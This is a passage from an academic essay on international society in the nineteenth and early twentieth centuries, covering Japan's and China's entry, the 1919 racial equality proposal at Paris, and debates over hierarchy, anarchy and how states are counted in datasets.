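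For the next two decades Japan and China competed to control the Korean court. In 1884 Korean reformers, with help from the Japanese legation, seized the palace and held it for three days until Chinese troops drove them out. An editorial of March 1885, which scholars usually attribute to Fukuzawa, urged Japan to treat China and Korea as Westerners did. In 1894 Japan and China both sent troops to Korea during a peasant uprising. Japan refused to withdraw, demanded reforms of the Korean government and occupied the royal palace in July. War with China followed within days, and Fukuzawa called it a war between civilization and barbarism.

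Japan took care over how its war with China looked abroad. Legal advisers went with its armies, and one of them, Ariga Nagao, published a book in French arguing that Japan had observed the laws of war. But Japanese soldiers killed large numbers of prisoners and civilians at Port Arthur in November 1894, and Western newspapers reported it. In the peace treaty of April 1895, China recognized Korea's independence, gave up Taiwan and promised an indemnity of 200 million taels. The two countries' first treaty, signed in 1871, had been equal, and each side's consuls judged their own nationals in the other's ports. Under a new treaty in 1896, only Japan kept that right.

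### A member and a new dominator

Japan's admission ended most of the domination it had suffered, including the foreign consular courts, but domination continued in the region. Japan took Taiwan from the Qing empire, annexed the Ryukyu kingdom, and in 1910 colonized Korea, which had mostly governed itself as a Chinese tributary. The European powers kept their own privileges in China, so Japan joined the dominating powers without replacing any of them. Bull and Watson expected members to learn restraint and mutual recognition, which fits how Japan dealt with Britain in these years but not how it dealt with Korea.

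Conquest does not appear to have been a condition of entry. Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in a treaty signed on 16 July 1894, a week before the Japanese occupied the palace in Seoul, and it had chiefly wanted dependable courts and access to the Japanese interior. The British and American ministers had objected to the Taiwan expedition, and the American minister barred his country's ships and citizens from taking part. Victory did raise Japan's standing, and Britain made an alliance with it in 1902. The art critic Okakura Tenshin wrote bitterly in 1906 that the West had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilized once it began "wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

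### China's more reluctant course

China met the same powers earlier than Japan did but changed less. In 1861 Prince Gong, the emperor's half-brother, proposed China's first office for dealing with Western countries and promised to abolish it once affairs had become simpler. China built arsenals and shipyards, and the dockyard at Fuzhou had produced fifteen vessels by 1874. But it sent no resident minister abroad until the late 1870s, and many officials saw the posting as a kind of exile. Suzuki classes this as strategic learning. Most of the elite thought China at least as civilized as Europe, so they felt little shame at being ranked below it. They wanted enough weapons to keep the Europeans out and saw no reason to remake their state to raise its rank.

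Watanabe and Shangguan (2018), in *How Did Two Daos Perceive the International Differently?*, offer a different explanation. Japanese readers learned international law largely from the Chinese translation of Henry Wheaton's textbook, which called it the "public law of the myriad nations". Chinese and Japanese share the character for "public", but the two countries understood it differently. In Chinese thought there could be only one public, and it was universal, so if two claims to be public conflicted, one had to be private. In Japan the word meant something closer to authority, and a body could be public to those below it and private to those above. On this view, Chinese scholars had to decide whether European law was universal before they could accept it, while the Japanese could accept it as the rule of whoever was currently stronger.

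The two explanations are compatible, because anyone who believed that China's own order was universal also had a reason not to care about a European ranking. But Watanabe and Shangguan cite Suzuki among those who think that China overlooked the brutality of world politics. This hardly matches Suzuki's thesis, in which Chinese officials describe that brutality at length.

The contrast between the two countries is weakest in Korea. After a mutiny there in 1882, China sent troops, abducted the king's father and obtained trade rules that called Korea a dependency and let Chinese officials judge Chinese merchants on Korean soil. From 1885 a Chinese resident in Seoul, Yuan Shikai, interfered in the government almost daily. China was using treaty-port methods on a neighbour without trying to join the society that had invented them. Japan may not have needed a new identity to learn those methods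 either. The main thing it took from Europe that China did not was the justification for using them.

### What else could explain Japan's expansion?

Suzuki does not claim that socialization was the only cause. The most common alternative explanation is security. Russia founded Vladivostok in 1860, and Japanese strategists feared that Russia or another power would take Korea next. In 1880 Yamagata Aritomo, who built the Meiji army, warned that China was rearming. Suzuki rejects the theory that states without a common government always compete for survival, because it cannot explain why China and Japan lived mostly in peace for centuries and then stopped. That objection applies only to a theory that ignores change. Steamships and a Russian port on the Sea of Japan were new, and they could have alarmed even a Japanese government that did not care about being civilized. Security explains the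 struggle over Korea well, but it is a poor explanation for the attack on a few Taiwanese villages that threatened nobody in Japan.

Domestic politics better explains Japan's 1874 expedition to Taiwan. The reforms had cost the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, their privileges, and several leaders wanted a foreign war to keep them occupied. Kido had once favoured invading Korea for this reason, though by 1873 he thought the country should settle its own affairs first. When the government decided against a Korean war that year, Saigō Takamori and other ministers resigned, and one of them, Etō Shinpei, led a samurai revolt early in 1874. A few months later Saigō's younger brother sailed for Taiwan with the expedition, although the government had told him to wait. Neither the revolt nor his disobedience suggests that the government carefully planned the expedition to impress Western observers.

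Japan's ambitions in the region were also older than its contact with international society. Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592, intending to go on to China, and Satsuma conquered Ryukyu in 1609. Suzuki himself found that East Asia's hierarchy centred on China only in theory, and that China and Japan ran competing systems of tribute with Korea and Ryukyu, according to Ariane Knüsel, a historian who reviewed his later book. Japan therefore wanted a higher rank than China allowed it long before Europeans offered another way of ranking states.

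These rival explanations account for why Japan expanded better than for how it did so. Hideyoshi also sent an army to conquer Korea, but unlike Meiji Japan he did not ask it to sign a declaration of independence. Samurai discontent does not explain why Japan wanted consular courts, why it described villagers in Taiwan as ownerless savages, or why a Japanese lawyer wrote an account of the war of 1894 in French. Suzuki's account explains these facts well, and they make his case for learning strong. It is weaker at explaining why Japan went to war when it did.

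Suzuki's *Civilization and Empire* (2009) developed the argument at book length. Knüsel praises its attention to Chinese and Japanese choices but does not think its findings are really new, since historians already knew that Japan had modernized on Western lines and become an imperial power. She also points out that Suzuki describes his sources only as elite writings and never explains how he selected them, and she asks whether other members of the elite would have given a different picture. The selection matters because his claim is about beliefs, and a few dozen quotations from ministers and famous authors show that the idea of two sets of rules was circulating, but not how many policymakers believed it.

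Suzuki treats the way officials justified themselves as evidence of the norms they had accepted. But a cynical government seeking British approval in 1894 would also have talked about civilization, so the speeches cannot show whether Japanese ministers believed what they said. The speeches are still evidence about the society Japan was joining, because they show which arguments the ministers expected to work in London and Paris.

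Knüsel also complains that by calling the war of 1894–95 an unfortunate by-product of European expansion, Suzuki makes China and Japan look passive, which he had set out to avoid. Japanese writers at the time thought their country had a choice. In 1887 the journalist Nakae Chōmin published a satire in which two guests argue about Japan's future. One wants it to disarm and become a small democracy that relies on moral example, and the other wants it to conquer a large, weak neighbour before the Europeans do. Their host recommends peaceful relations with China and an army kept for defence.

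## Was race a condition of membership?

By 1919 Japan had met the standard of civilization as fully as any non-European state could. Foreign consuls no longer tried their own nationals on its soil, Britain had been its ally for seventeen years, and it attended the Paris Peace Conference as one of five great powers. Yet Australia shut out Japanese settlers, California barred them from owning farmland, and the United States would not let them become citizens. Bull and Watson's account implies that a state could win equal standing by meeting the standard, so this treatment needs explaining.

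Scholars who say that race governed membership can mean three things. Race may have caused exclusion, if Europeans refused to recognize governments because their people were not white. It may only have justified exclusion, if Europeans wanted land, trade or security and used race as an excuse. Or it may have remained a barrier to equal treatment, if states that passed the civilizational test were still treated worse afterwards. Recognition of a Black-ruled state would show that race alone did not keep a country out, but race could still have affected how others treated that country.

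### Haiti, Liberia and Ethiopia

Haiti is the best evidence that race could cause exclusion. Its people, most of whom had been enslaved, defeated a French army and declared independence in 1804. France recognized the new state in 1825 in exchange for a huge indemnity, but the United States waited until 1862, although it had recognized Mexico and Colombia soon after they broke away from Spain. In 1826 Senator Robert Hayne of South Carolina told the Senate that it "never can" acknowledge Haiti's independence, because he feared what a successful slave revolt would mean for the South. Congress changed the policy once the Southern states had seceded. Even here, race had its effect through an interest in slavery, and it delayed recognition but did not prevent it.

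In 1915, after a crowd in Port-au-Prince killed the president, American marines occupied Haiti and stayed for nineteen years. The Wilson administration wanted to keep Germany out of the Caribbean and to secure repayment of Haiti's debts. Its secretary of state, Robert Lansing, wrote privately that Haiti and Liberia had shown that Africans had no capacity for political organization. American troops also occupied Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic in these years, so Washington did not intervene only where the government was Black. In Haiti, race mostly served to justify a decision Washington had made on other grounds. Haiti nevertheless signed the Treaty of Versailles as a sovereign state while the marines were still there.

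Black American settlers founded Liberia on the West African coast. It declared independence in 1847, and Britain recognized it the next year. Britain and France later took parts of the territory Liberia claimed, and from 1912 foreign officials collected its customs revenue to repay a loan. In 1930 a League of Nations commission found that Liberian officials had been shipping forced labourers to the Spanish island of Fernando Po. European colonies also relied on forced labour, but the League sent no such commission to any of them.

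Ethiopia won recognition by defeating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The historian Harold Marcus found that European writers then began to describe Ethiopians as white or nearly white, which suggests that a state's power sometimes affected how Europeans classified its people by race. When Ethiopia applied to join the League in 1923, it had to promise to suppress slavery, although slavery remained lawful in Britain's own protectorate of Sierra Leone until 1928. Italy invaded in 1935 and told the League that Ethiopia was too barbarous to be a member. The other members voted for economic sanctions against Italy but left out oil. They did nothing for Austria, a white member, when Germany annexed it in 1938, so race cannot be the whole reason they failed Ethiopia.

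These three states show that Black rule did not keep a country out by itself, though the members watched such countries more closely and excused intervention in them more easily. A comparison within the British Empire suggests that race had a larger effect there. Britain annexed Asante in 1901 and defeated the two Boer republics of South Africa in 1902. By 1910 the Boers were governing a self-ruling Union of South Africa, which became a founding member of the League. Asante did not become part of a self-governing sovereign state until Ghana's independence in 1957. Britain had justified the war against the Boers partly by how badly they governed, which weakens the explanation that it treated them differently because they were already civilized.

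### Why Japan's emigrants could not get in

In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer, a founder of the Institut de droit international, predicted that ethnology, "the science of races", would transform international law. In the same book he wrote that if the Japanese kept up their progress for another twenty years, the question of recognizing them fully might have to be decided. Lorimer believed in racial science, but he thought that Japan might qualify for full recognition.

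Other writers saw this prospect as a threat. Charles Pearson, an English historian who had been a minister in the Australian colony of Victoria, forecast in 1893 that Asian and African states would one day have fleets in European seas and be "invited to international conferences". Australia's first prime minister, Edmund Barton, read from Pearson's book in the 1901 debate on immigration. The attorney general, Alfred Deakin, told parliament that the "good qualities" of Asian peoples, such as their energy and endurance, made them dangerous competitors.

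The resulting law did not mention race. An officer could ask any immigrant to write down fifty words in a European language, and could choose one the person did not know. Japan's consul in Sydney objected only to Japanese people being grouped with Pacific Islanders, Indians and Africans. He wrote that Japan's standard of civilization was "so much higher" than theirs that it was an insult to treat them alike. In 1905 the Australian parliament dropped the word "European" to avoid offending Japan, but officers continued to use European languages.

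Australia barred Japanese settlers whatever their skills, while its governments paid to bring in British workers. Australian trade unions said they were protecting wages, which explains some of the opposition to poor immigrants but not this difference in treatment. Japan could not remove the bar by reforming its courts or winning another war.

### The proposal of February 1919

Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, found that the Japanese government instructed its delegates only to seek guarantees against "the disadvantages to Japan" that racial prejudice might cause in a League of Nations. The government had no plan to abolish racial discrimination throughout the world. The diplomats Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi had to turn these instructions into a text. Both had dealt with the dispute over California's land law in 1913, Makino as foreign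 minister and Chinda as ambassador in Washington.

The Japanese delegates first took their drafts to Colonel Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's adviser, and Wilson was willing to propose one of them himself. The British objected because the Dominions (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa) controlled their own immigration. On 13 February the Japanese therefore put their own version to the League of Nations Commission, which was drafting the League's covenant, as an addition to an article on religious freedom that Wilson favoured. Members of the League would agree to give all foreigners from other member states, as soon as possible, equal and just treatment, without distinction "either in law or in fact, on account of their race or nationality".

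Makino presented it cautiously, saying he was not asking for equality at once. Robert Cecil, speaking for the British Empire, called the aim noble and asked for a postponement. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, thought it better not to mention race or religion for the moment, and the French also preferred to leave out both. Wellington Koo of China sympathized but was waiting for instructions. Brazil, Romania and Czechoslovakia supported Japan. Most of the commission then agreed to drop the whole article, so the attempt to add race to it also led to the loss of Wilson's clause on religious freedom.

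### Hughes and the Dominions

The government in Tokyo told the delegates to try again. By March it mainly wanted the other powers to accept the principle, even if it had no practical effect, and Makino and Chinda spent the month looking for wording the Dominions would accept. At a meeting on 25 March the Canadian prime minister, Robert Borden, suggested endorsing equality between nations and just treatment of their nationals. Everyone agreed except the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, who walked out. He threatened to attack the proposal in a public session and to refuse to sign the covenant. The South African prime minister, Louis Botha, told Makino in confidence that he thought Hughes was mad.

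Hughes was facing an election, but he also had an argument. According to a press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, he and the New Zealand prime minister, William Massey, said that the covenant should not contain an empty diplomatic phrase. They feared that a later Japanese government could use it to bring every racial question before the League. *Wants of Japan*, also in Papers Past, reports that Makino assured an American reporter at the start of April that Japan did not wish to impose its labourers on anyone. But at the end of March the South African minister Jan Smuts had reported that Hughes might accept a text that exempted immigration and naturalization, and the Japanese had turned it down because they thought the League would eventually have to deal with these questions. Hughes's suspicion therefore had some basis, although the wording would have obliged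 Australia to do very little.

The Japanese government believed Britain could have overruled Australia, because it saw the Dominions as subordinate to Britain, its ally. Cecil sympathized with the Japanese but told them that only the Dominions could settle the matter. The British government chose to disappoint an ally rather than interfere with a Dominion's immigration policy.

### The vote of 11 April

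At the commission's last meeting, on 11 April, Makino proposed that the covenant's preamble endorse "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". The proposal no longer included the word "race" or any definite obligation.

Cecil replied that the words were either too vague to have any effect or important enough to let the League interfere in domestic affairs. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, which summarizes the minutes, adds that Cecil thought Japan's permanent seat on the League's council already made it equal to the other great powers. Chinda answered that if the commission rejected the amendment, the Japanese public would conclude that the League did not regard its members as equals.

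Vittorio Orlando, the Italian prime minister, said that perhaps nobody should have raised the question, but that once raised, it had only one answer. Léon Bourgeois of France called the amendment an indisputable principle of justice. Koo spoke for it even though China and Japan were quarrelling over Shandong, the Chinese province where Japan had seized Germany's concessions. Venizelos had changed his mind because the text now dealt with nations instead of races, and the Czechoslovak delegate also supported it. Roman Dmowski of Poland was sympathetic but objected that the preamble would state a principle that no article developed. Woodrow Wilson avoided opposing the principle but warned that a public debate would inflame the prejudices he wanted to quiet.

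The Japanese asked for a vote, with seventeen of the commission's nineteen members present. Shimazu counts eleven in favour: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Czechoslovakia, Greece and Serbia. Votes against were not counted. The six who did not support the amendment were the two Americans, Cecil, and the delegates of Poland, Portugal and Romania. Florence Wilson reports instead that the commission rejected it by seventeen to eleven, which is impossible in a body of nineteen. She seems to have read eleven votes out of seventeen as a defeat. She also lists Poland as a supporter. The Japanese delegation's telegram to Tokyo wrongly recorded Brazil as opposed, which nearly caused a diplomatic incident.

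Wilson, as chair, accepted that a majority supported the amendment but ruled that it had failed because it had met strong opposition and the commission's decisions had to be unanimous. Makino and the French objected. The day before, the commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority vote. The Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919), a New Zealand newspaper report, relays a bitter complaint from the Paris paper *Le Matin* that America accepted majorities only when they suited it. Cecil had told the Japanese in February that a majority would not be enough for something so important, so Wilson did not invent the unanimity requirement that day. But the choice of Geneva shows that he was willing to make exceptions.

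The ruling allowed the United States to stop the proposal without openly voting against it. House had warned the Japanese at the end of March that hostility on the West Coast would probably force him to side with the British, and opponents of the League in the Senate were already using the proposal against Wilson. Shimazu nevertheless thinks domestic politics mattered less than Wilson's determination to create the League almost whatever it took, which made an Australian walkout more dangerous to him than a disappointed Japan. In a centenary report carried by the radio station KWIT (2019), the historian Chris Suh puts more weight on Americans' sense of racial superiority. The two explanations are compatible, because Wilson would have had less to fear from the Senate and the West Coast if fewer voters had felt racially superior.

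### What did Japan want, and whom would the text have covered?

Apart from immigration, Shimazu finds two motives for the proposal. Japan was the only non-white great power and expected Britain and the United States to dominate the League, so it wanted a guarantee of its rank. The prime minister, Hara Takashi, also needed something to show those at home who opposed joining. She doubts the theory, popular among the American and Chinese delegates, that Japan invented the proposal as a bargaining chip for Shandong. Britain had promised in 1917 to support Japan's claim there, so the delegates had little reason to think they needed a bargaining chip when they left Tokyo. At the public session on 28 April, Makino merely restated Japan's position, and two days later the great powers gave Japan what it wanted in Shandong.

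Others hoped for more. In January 1919 the Black American businesswoman Madam C. J. Walker helped found the International League for Darker People, which made contact with a Japanese publisher. But the Japanese government was uneasy about such movements, and when a Liberian supporter approached Makino about racial equality, Makino referred him to the French prime minister.

Japan was meanwhile suppressing mass demonstrations for independence in Korea, which had begun on 1 March 1919. Japanese police and soldiers killed at least hundreds of Koreans, and thousands by some estimates. Four days after the vote in Paris, soldiers shut more than twenty men in a church in the village of Jeam-ri, fired on them and burned the church down. Shimazu says the Japanese government saw no hypocrisy in making its demand in Paris while discriminating against Koreans and Chinese, because it was not asking for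 universal equality.

The February text would have covered only foreigners from member states. It would have given nothing to Black Americans in the United States or to Koreans in Korea. A Korean in California, however, was legally a Japanese subject and could have claimed equal treatment there. A visitor from Liberia or Haiti might have had the right to sit in an Alabama railway carriage that was closed by law to Black Americans. Japan would have taken on duties too, since it restricted Chinese labourers. The April text contained no such specific promise, and a government could have signed it and kept all its discriminatory laws.

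Even so, the other governments' objections suggest that some members of the society Japan had joined opposed racial equality itself. The Dominion leaders told the Japanese on 25 March that they disliked the word "equality" because it would also apply to Chinese and Indians. If they had objected only to losing control over immigration, the April text should have satisfied them. Australia feared that this text would be a first step, but Cecil could not accept it even though he expected little to come of it.

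### Race in the 1984 volume and after

John Vincent's chapter "Racial Equality" is in the part of *The Expansion of International Society* on the challenge to Western dominance, not the part on how non-European states entered. This placement suggests that race came up mainly when non-Western peoples objected to racial inequality. The chapters on entry measure progress toward a legal and diplomatic standard, but they do not explain why Japan still felt insecure after meeting it.

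Vincent did not play down the events of 1919. He observed that people could have read the racial equality principle Japan proposed as covering every race, and that its consequences for White Australia and for the treatment of Black Americans counted against it. Shimazu quotes this passage and objects that it mistakes a narrow Japanese demand for a universal one. Vincent was right, however, about how the principle's opponents understood it. Over the following decades it came to mean what they had feared, most visibly in the campaign against white rule in southern Africa.

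She also questions how the English School defined a great power. Wight and Bull looked for military strength, wide interests, recognition by others and a part in managing the system. Japan seemed to qualify, but from late March 1919 the American, British, French and Italian leaders met without it. They said they were discussing European questions, and Japan had fought little in Europe, so its exclusion was not necessarily racial, but the Japanese saw it as another sign that their rank was not secure.

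The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had put race at the centre much earlier. In 1900 he told a Pan-African conference in London that the problem of the twentieth century was "the problem of the color line", the question of how far racial difference would decide who could share in the modern world. His 1915 essay "The African Roots of War" traced the First World War to European rivalry over colonies and argued that white workers received a share of the proceeds. Du Bois connected the treatment of Africans to relations among the great powers, a link that Bull and Watson's volume left largely unexamined.

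Marilyn Lake and Henry Reynolds trace this idea's history in detail in *Drawing the Global Colour Line* (2008). They follow the literacy test from Mississippi, which adopted it in 1890 to stop Black men from voting, to the British colony of Natal in 1897 and then to Australia. Politicians in these places read the same books, copied one another's laws and called their societies "white men's countries". This is strong evidence that race was a barrier in its own right, because the governments were excluding peoples who were succeeding by European standards. It is less useful for explaining why Britain recognized some governments and conquered others, since land and trade can explain much of that.

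In *White World Order, Black Power Politics* (2015), Robert Vitalis shows that the field of international relations in the United States began largely as a study of how white people should govern others. The *Journal of Race Development*, founded in 1910, became the *Journal of International Relations* in 1919 and soon merged into *Foreign Affairs*. Black scholars at Howard University, among them Alain Locke, Ralph Bunche and Merze Tate, criticized this work, and later histories of the field mostly ignored them. Vitalis's evidence helps explain why accounts like Bull's could begin with relations among sovereign states and leave race for later.

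### Were civilization and race separate tests?

A defender of Bull and Watson can reply that civilization and race were different tests, since a people could become civilized but could not change its race, and that only civilization decided which states got in. In *Deminutio Capitis*, Fletcher (2020) describes civilization as a ranking of societies along a single line of progress, on which those behind could catch up. He also reports the historian Anthony Pagden's point that the Romans, unlike the Greeks, did not use "barbarian" as an ethnic label and could extend citizenship to conquered peoples.

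Butcher (2020), in *Nature's Empire*, draws a similar distinction within Victorian Britain. The language of civilization divided the world into civilized and uncivilized peoples, while a newer language drawn from Darwin placed every nation in the same struggle for existence. Butcher calls this a "standard of nature" and finds that it did not follow the division between Europe and everyone else. American policy fits this finding well. In the 1920s Congress also cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe, often on the ground that Italians, Slavs and Jews were of inferior stock, although Italy was a great power and had never faced a test of civilization.

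The distinction is useful, but officials did not always keep to it. Australia's dictation test was presented as a test of education but worked as a test of race. The lawyers whom Tzouvala studied also mixed the two ideas. And because the standard of civilization had no fixed threshold, a judge who thought Africans incapable of government could keep finding reasons why an African state was not ready.

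The reply holds best for the recognition of states. Haiti, Liberia, Ethiopia and Japan were all recognized, and Japan's rise closely followed its treaties and victories. The reply fails for what membership gave a state's people. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Takao Ozawa, who had lived in the country for twenty years, could not become a citizen because he was not white. Two years later Congress barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, which excluded the Japanese, even though the formula it used for Europeans would have admitted only a couple of hundred of them a year.

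Japanese governments also used the grievance. In 1932, while defending Japan's war in China before the League, its delegate complained that Japanese nationals could not enter America or the countries of the South Seas. According to a report in Papers Past, he asked what Japan could do if it were ejected from China too.

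## Was the wider order anarchy or hierarchy?

Bull called his book *The Anarchical Society* because he was writing about recognized states, which had no government above them. But in 1900, hundreds of millions of people in Asia and Africa lived under governments that took orders from London, Paris or another imperial capital. Bull's critics conclude that hierarchy was the main structure of the modern world and that equality under anarchy existed only among the states at the top.

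Keene's dual-order thesis is a moderate version of this argument, since it accepts Bull's description of Europe. Hobson (2014) goes further in *The Twin Self-Delusions of IR*. Scholars of international relations (IR) normally say that they study legally equal sovereigns under anarchy, and Hobson argues that this axiom masks how far they have promoted and defended hierarchy.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "anarchy". The encyclopedia-style survey *Anarchy in International Relations* distinguishes two senses besides disorder: the lack of a common superior, and a horizontal relation between nominally equal states. In 1900, relations between Britain and France were anarchic in both senses. Relations between Britain and China were anarchic only in the first, because the two had no common superior but their treaties were unequal. A critic can therefore deny that most governments dealt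 with one another as equals without showing that they had a common superior.

### Forms of rank

Stronger governments held authority or privileges over weaker ones in several ways, and the weaker government kept more power under some than under others.

- In a formal empire, the imperial power removes the local government and rules through its own officials. Britain annexed the Punjab in 1849, pensioned off its ten-year-old maharaja and put a board of administrators in his place.
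- In a protectorate, the local ruler stays but gives up control of foreign relations, and often much else. France invaded Tunisia in 1881 and took charge of its foreign relations. Two years later the ruler, the bey, promised to carry out whatever administrative, judicial and financial reforms the French government thought useful.
- The British refused to define the limits of their paramountcy over the Indian princes. In 1926 the viceroy, Lord Reading, told the ruler of Hyderabad, the largest princely state by population, that British supremacy did not rest on treaties alone and that no prince could negotiate with the British government as an equal. The British even ranked the princes by the number of guns in their ceremonial salutes, from 21 for the grandest down to nine, and most had no salute at all.
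- Extraterritoriality is the legal term for the exemption that foreigners enjoyed under consular courts. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off Japan. The captain and his European crew got away in the boats, but all 25 Japanese passengers drowned. Only a British court could try the captain. An inquiry under the British consul in Kobe cleared him, and after a public outcry another British court sentenced him to three months in prison.
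- Unequal treaties usually fixed the weaker side's tariffs as well. In 1855 Siam agreed with Britain to charge no more than three per cent on imports, and it did not regain control of its tariff until the 1920s.

A government could be subject to several of these at once. No European power colonized Siam, for example, but Siam had both a fixed tariff and foreign courts.

Indirect rule was also extensive. According to 1891 census figures given in notes on colonial statistics on the Marxists Internet Archive, the princes' states covered about two-fifths of India and had 66 million of its 287 million people.

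### Britain's treaties against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a useful case for testing whether rank affected how governments dealt with one another, because Britain wanted the same thing from all of them. After abolishing its own slave trade in 1807, it spent decades persuading or forcing others to give up theirs. *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy* (Keene 2007) compares the treaties Britain made with European maritime powers, new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa, and "Native Chiefs" on the west African coast. Keene finds that the type of treaty varied with the identity of the partner.

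Britain's agreements against the slave trade differed in whether they gave both sides the right to search ships. Under the 1817 treaty between Britain and Spain, each navy could search the other country's merchant ships if it suspected them of carrying slaves. Courts with judges from both countries sat in Sierra Leone and Havana to decide whether a capture was lawful. Britain also paid Spain £400,000. The sultan of Muscat, who ruled Oman and much of the East African coast, agreed in 1822 that British warships could seize his subjects' ships if they carried slaves beyond a certain line at sea, but he received no right to search British ones.

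Britain signed the treaty with Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, in January 1852, days after its navy had bombarded the town and put a new king, Akitoye, on the throne. The treaty allowed Britain to put down the slave trade by force on his territory. If he broke his promises, he would face "a severe act of displeasure" from Queen Victoria. Britain annexed Lagos nine years later.

Keene thinks that a legal doctrine from the late eighteenth century was decisive in creating these differences. The doctrine held that treaties were an important source of international law, and it separated the "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples". Spain was more powerful than Lagos, and Keene accepts that relative strength also influenced the terms.

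Britain's treatment of the members of the family is a good check on this, because they were not equally strong. The United States refused to let British officers search its ships until 1862. France accepted mutual search in 1831 but insisted on trying its own ships in its own courts. Portugal could not hold out in the same way. In 1839, after negotiations had stalled, Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, and it passed a similar act against Brazil in 1845.

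Britain bullied weak states that it counted as civilized. But Portugal and Brazil could protest that Britain was violating their rights, while Akitoye's treaty gave Britain the right to attack him. In 1842 Portugal signed a reciprocal treaty, with its own judges on the courts, and Parliament repealed the act against Portugal. Strength explains much of what happened within the "civilized" group, but not why Portugal could return to reciprocal terms when no west African ruler was ever offered them.

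The British divided the world into more than two groups. According to McGregor's thesis on Lord Palmerston, who ran the Foreign Office for most of the 1830s, Palmerston made two distinctions. He separated "barbarous" from "civilised" nations by race, education and what he saw as civilised behaviour, and then separated the "civilised" from the "advanced" by their power, achievements and national character. A state like Portugal could therefore count as civilised but not advanced.

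### What do scholars mean by hierarchy?

Recent writers on hierarchy use the word in different senses. The American political scientist David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), means authority based on an exchange, in which a dominant state provides security and order and weaker states accept its right to instruct them on certain matters. His evidence comes mostly from the United States after 1950. He measures American authority over a country partly by the number of American troops stationed there, and finds that countries under more of it spend less on defence.

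In a 2006 article on sovereign inequalities, Jack Donnelly uses "hierarchy in anarchy" to mean unequal rights among states that have no ruler above them. The permanent seats on the League of Nations Council are an example, since the states that held them did not rule the other members but had a standing the others lacked.

Janice Bially Mattern and Ayşe Zarakol, in *Hierarchies in World Politics* (2016), define hierarchy most broadly, as any system that organizes actors into relations of superiority and inferiority, whether or not those at the bottom accept it. This would include rankings by race or civilization. They identify three ways such systems could work: by serving as a bargain, by giving actors in different positions different incentives, or by shaping what kinds of actors exist.

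How much of the nineteenth-century order counts as hierarchy depends on the definition. Lake's definition fits a small state that invites in a protector, but it is hard to call the treaty with Akitoye an exchange when the navy had just installed him. If hierarchy requires rightful authority, much colonial rule does not count, and the critics' case is weaker. Mattern and Zarakol's definition easily covers these cases and fits Keene's finding that British officials sorted rulers into classes before settling terms with them. But it counts almost any inequality as hierarchy, so finding hierarchy everywhere is unsurprising.

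### Watson's spectrum

One of the critics' best witnesses is Bull's own co-editor. Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, writes that he had become doubtful about sharp distinctions between systems of independent states, suzerain systems and empires. He preferred to place every system somewhere on a spectrum between absolute independence and absolute empire, neither of which occurs in practice. He divided it into four bands:

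- Independent states keep the final say over both their foreign and their domestic affairs, though alliances and agreements limit them.
- Under hegemony, one power or a small group can "lay down the law" about relations between states while leaving them independent at home. Watson's examples include the five great powers in Europe after 1815.
- Under dominion, an imperial authority partly determines how other communities govern themselves, but they remain separate states. He gives the British and the Indian princes as an example, alongside the Soviet Union and eastern Europe.
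- Under empire, officials at the centre administer other communities directly.

Watson compared systems moving along this spectrum to a pendulum whose lowest point is somewhere between hegemony and dominion. If systems are pulled toward that point, a world of fully independent states is as unusual as a world empire. He also asked whether empires typically have a core under direct rule, surrounded by layers of dominion and hegemony.

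Watson disagreed with Bull about anarchy. *Beyond the pendulum* (Costa Buranelli, 2023), a study of Watson's papers, quotes an underlined line from his lecture notes, "the theory assumes anarchy, but reality is a hegemony of the leading states". Watson had told Bull in the 1960s that "sovereignty" might get in the way of understanding societies that lacked the concept. He also wrote that suzerainty had been much more common in history than anarchy. Burles finds that Bull and Watson's 1984 account treats the international and the imperial as opposites, but Watson's later book places them on a single spectrum.

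Watson agrees with the critics only in part. His spectrum of four categories applies to ancient Sumer as readily as to Victorian Britain, so it does not treat Europe's empires as a special case, and race plays no part in it. He thought that hegemony involved continual dialogue between the leading powers and the rest, and that members often saw an advantage in accepting it. Costa Buranelli finds that Watson's writing on Africa was sometimes patronizing about the benefits of British rule, although Watson later became more critical of Western dominance.

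A single spectrum also fits the unequal treaties poorly. A hegemon in Watson's sense controls a state's foreign relations and leaves its domestic affairs alone, whereas the treaties did almost the reverse. The Qing government could still make war and alliances, but it could not set its own tariff or try a Briton for murder in Shanghai. Divisible sovereignty describes this better because it lets us ask which powers a government had lost instead of how much independence it had left overall.

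### How many states were there?

Watson reminded the British Committee in 1959 that Africa had had states before colonization. Political scientists who count states were slower to recognize this. Many of them rely on a list from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. According to a review of Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths's book *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books, the list has 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Butcher and Griffiths, who are political scientists, count about 219.

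The gap comes mainly from the inclusion rule. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), an entity before 1920 must have had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions, at the rank of chargé d'affaires or above, with both Britain and France. So a kingdom of several million people does not count if Britain and France kept no mission there. Butcher and Griffiths's alternative, set out in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020), requires a population of at least 10,000, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

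| | Correlates of War | International System(s) Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum population | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Recognition (before 1920) | Missions with both Britain and France | Sovereignty uncontested, or acknowledged by relevant actors |
| States in 1820 | 23 | About 219 |

The dataset has 482 states for 1816 to 2016. The earlier version, which required a population of at least 100,000, had 363. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, takes a middle course by adding polities whose treaties with Britain and France she found in the archives. Her list includes states missing from the Correlates of War list and gives earlier entry dates for many others.

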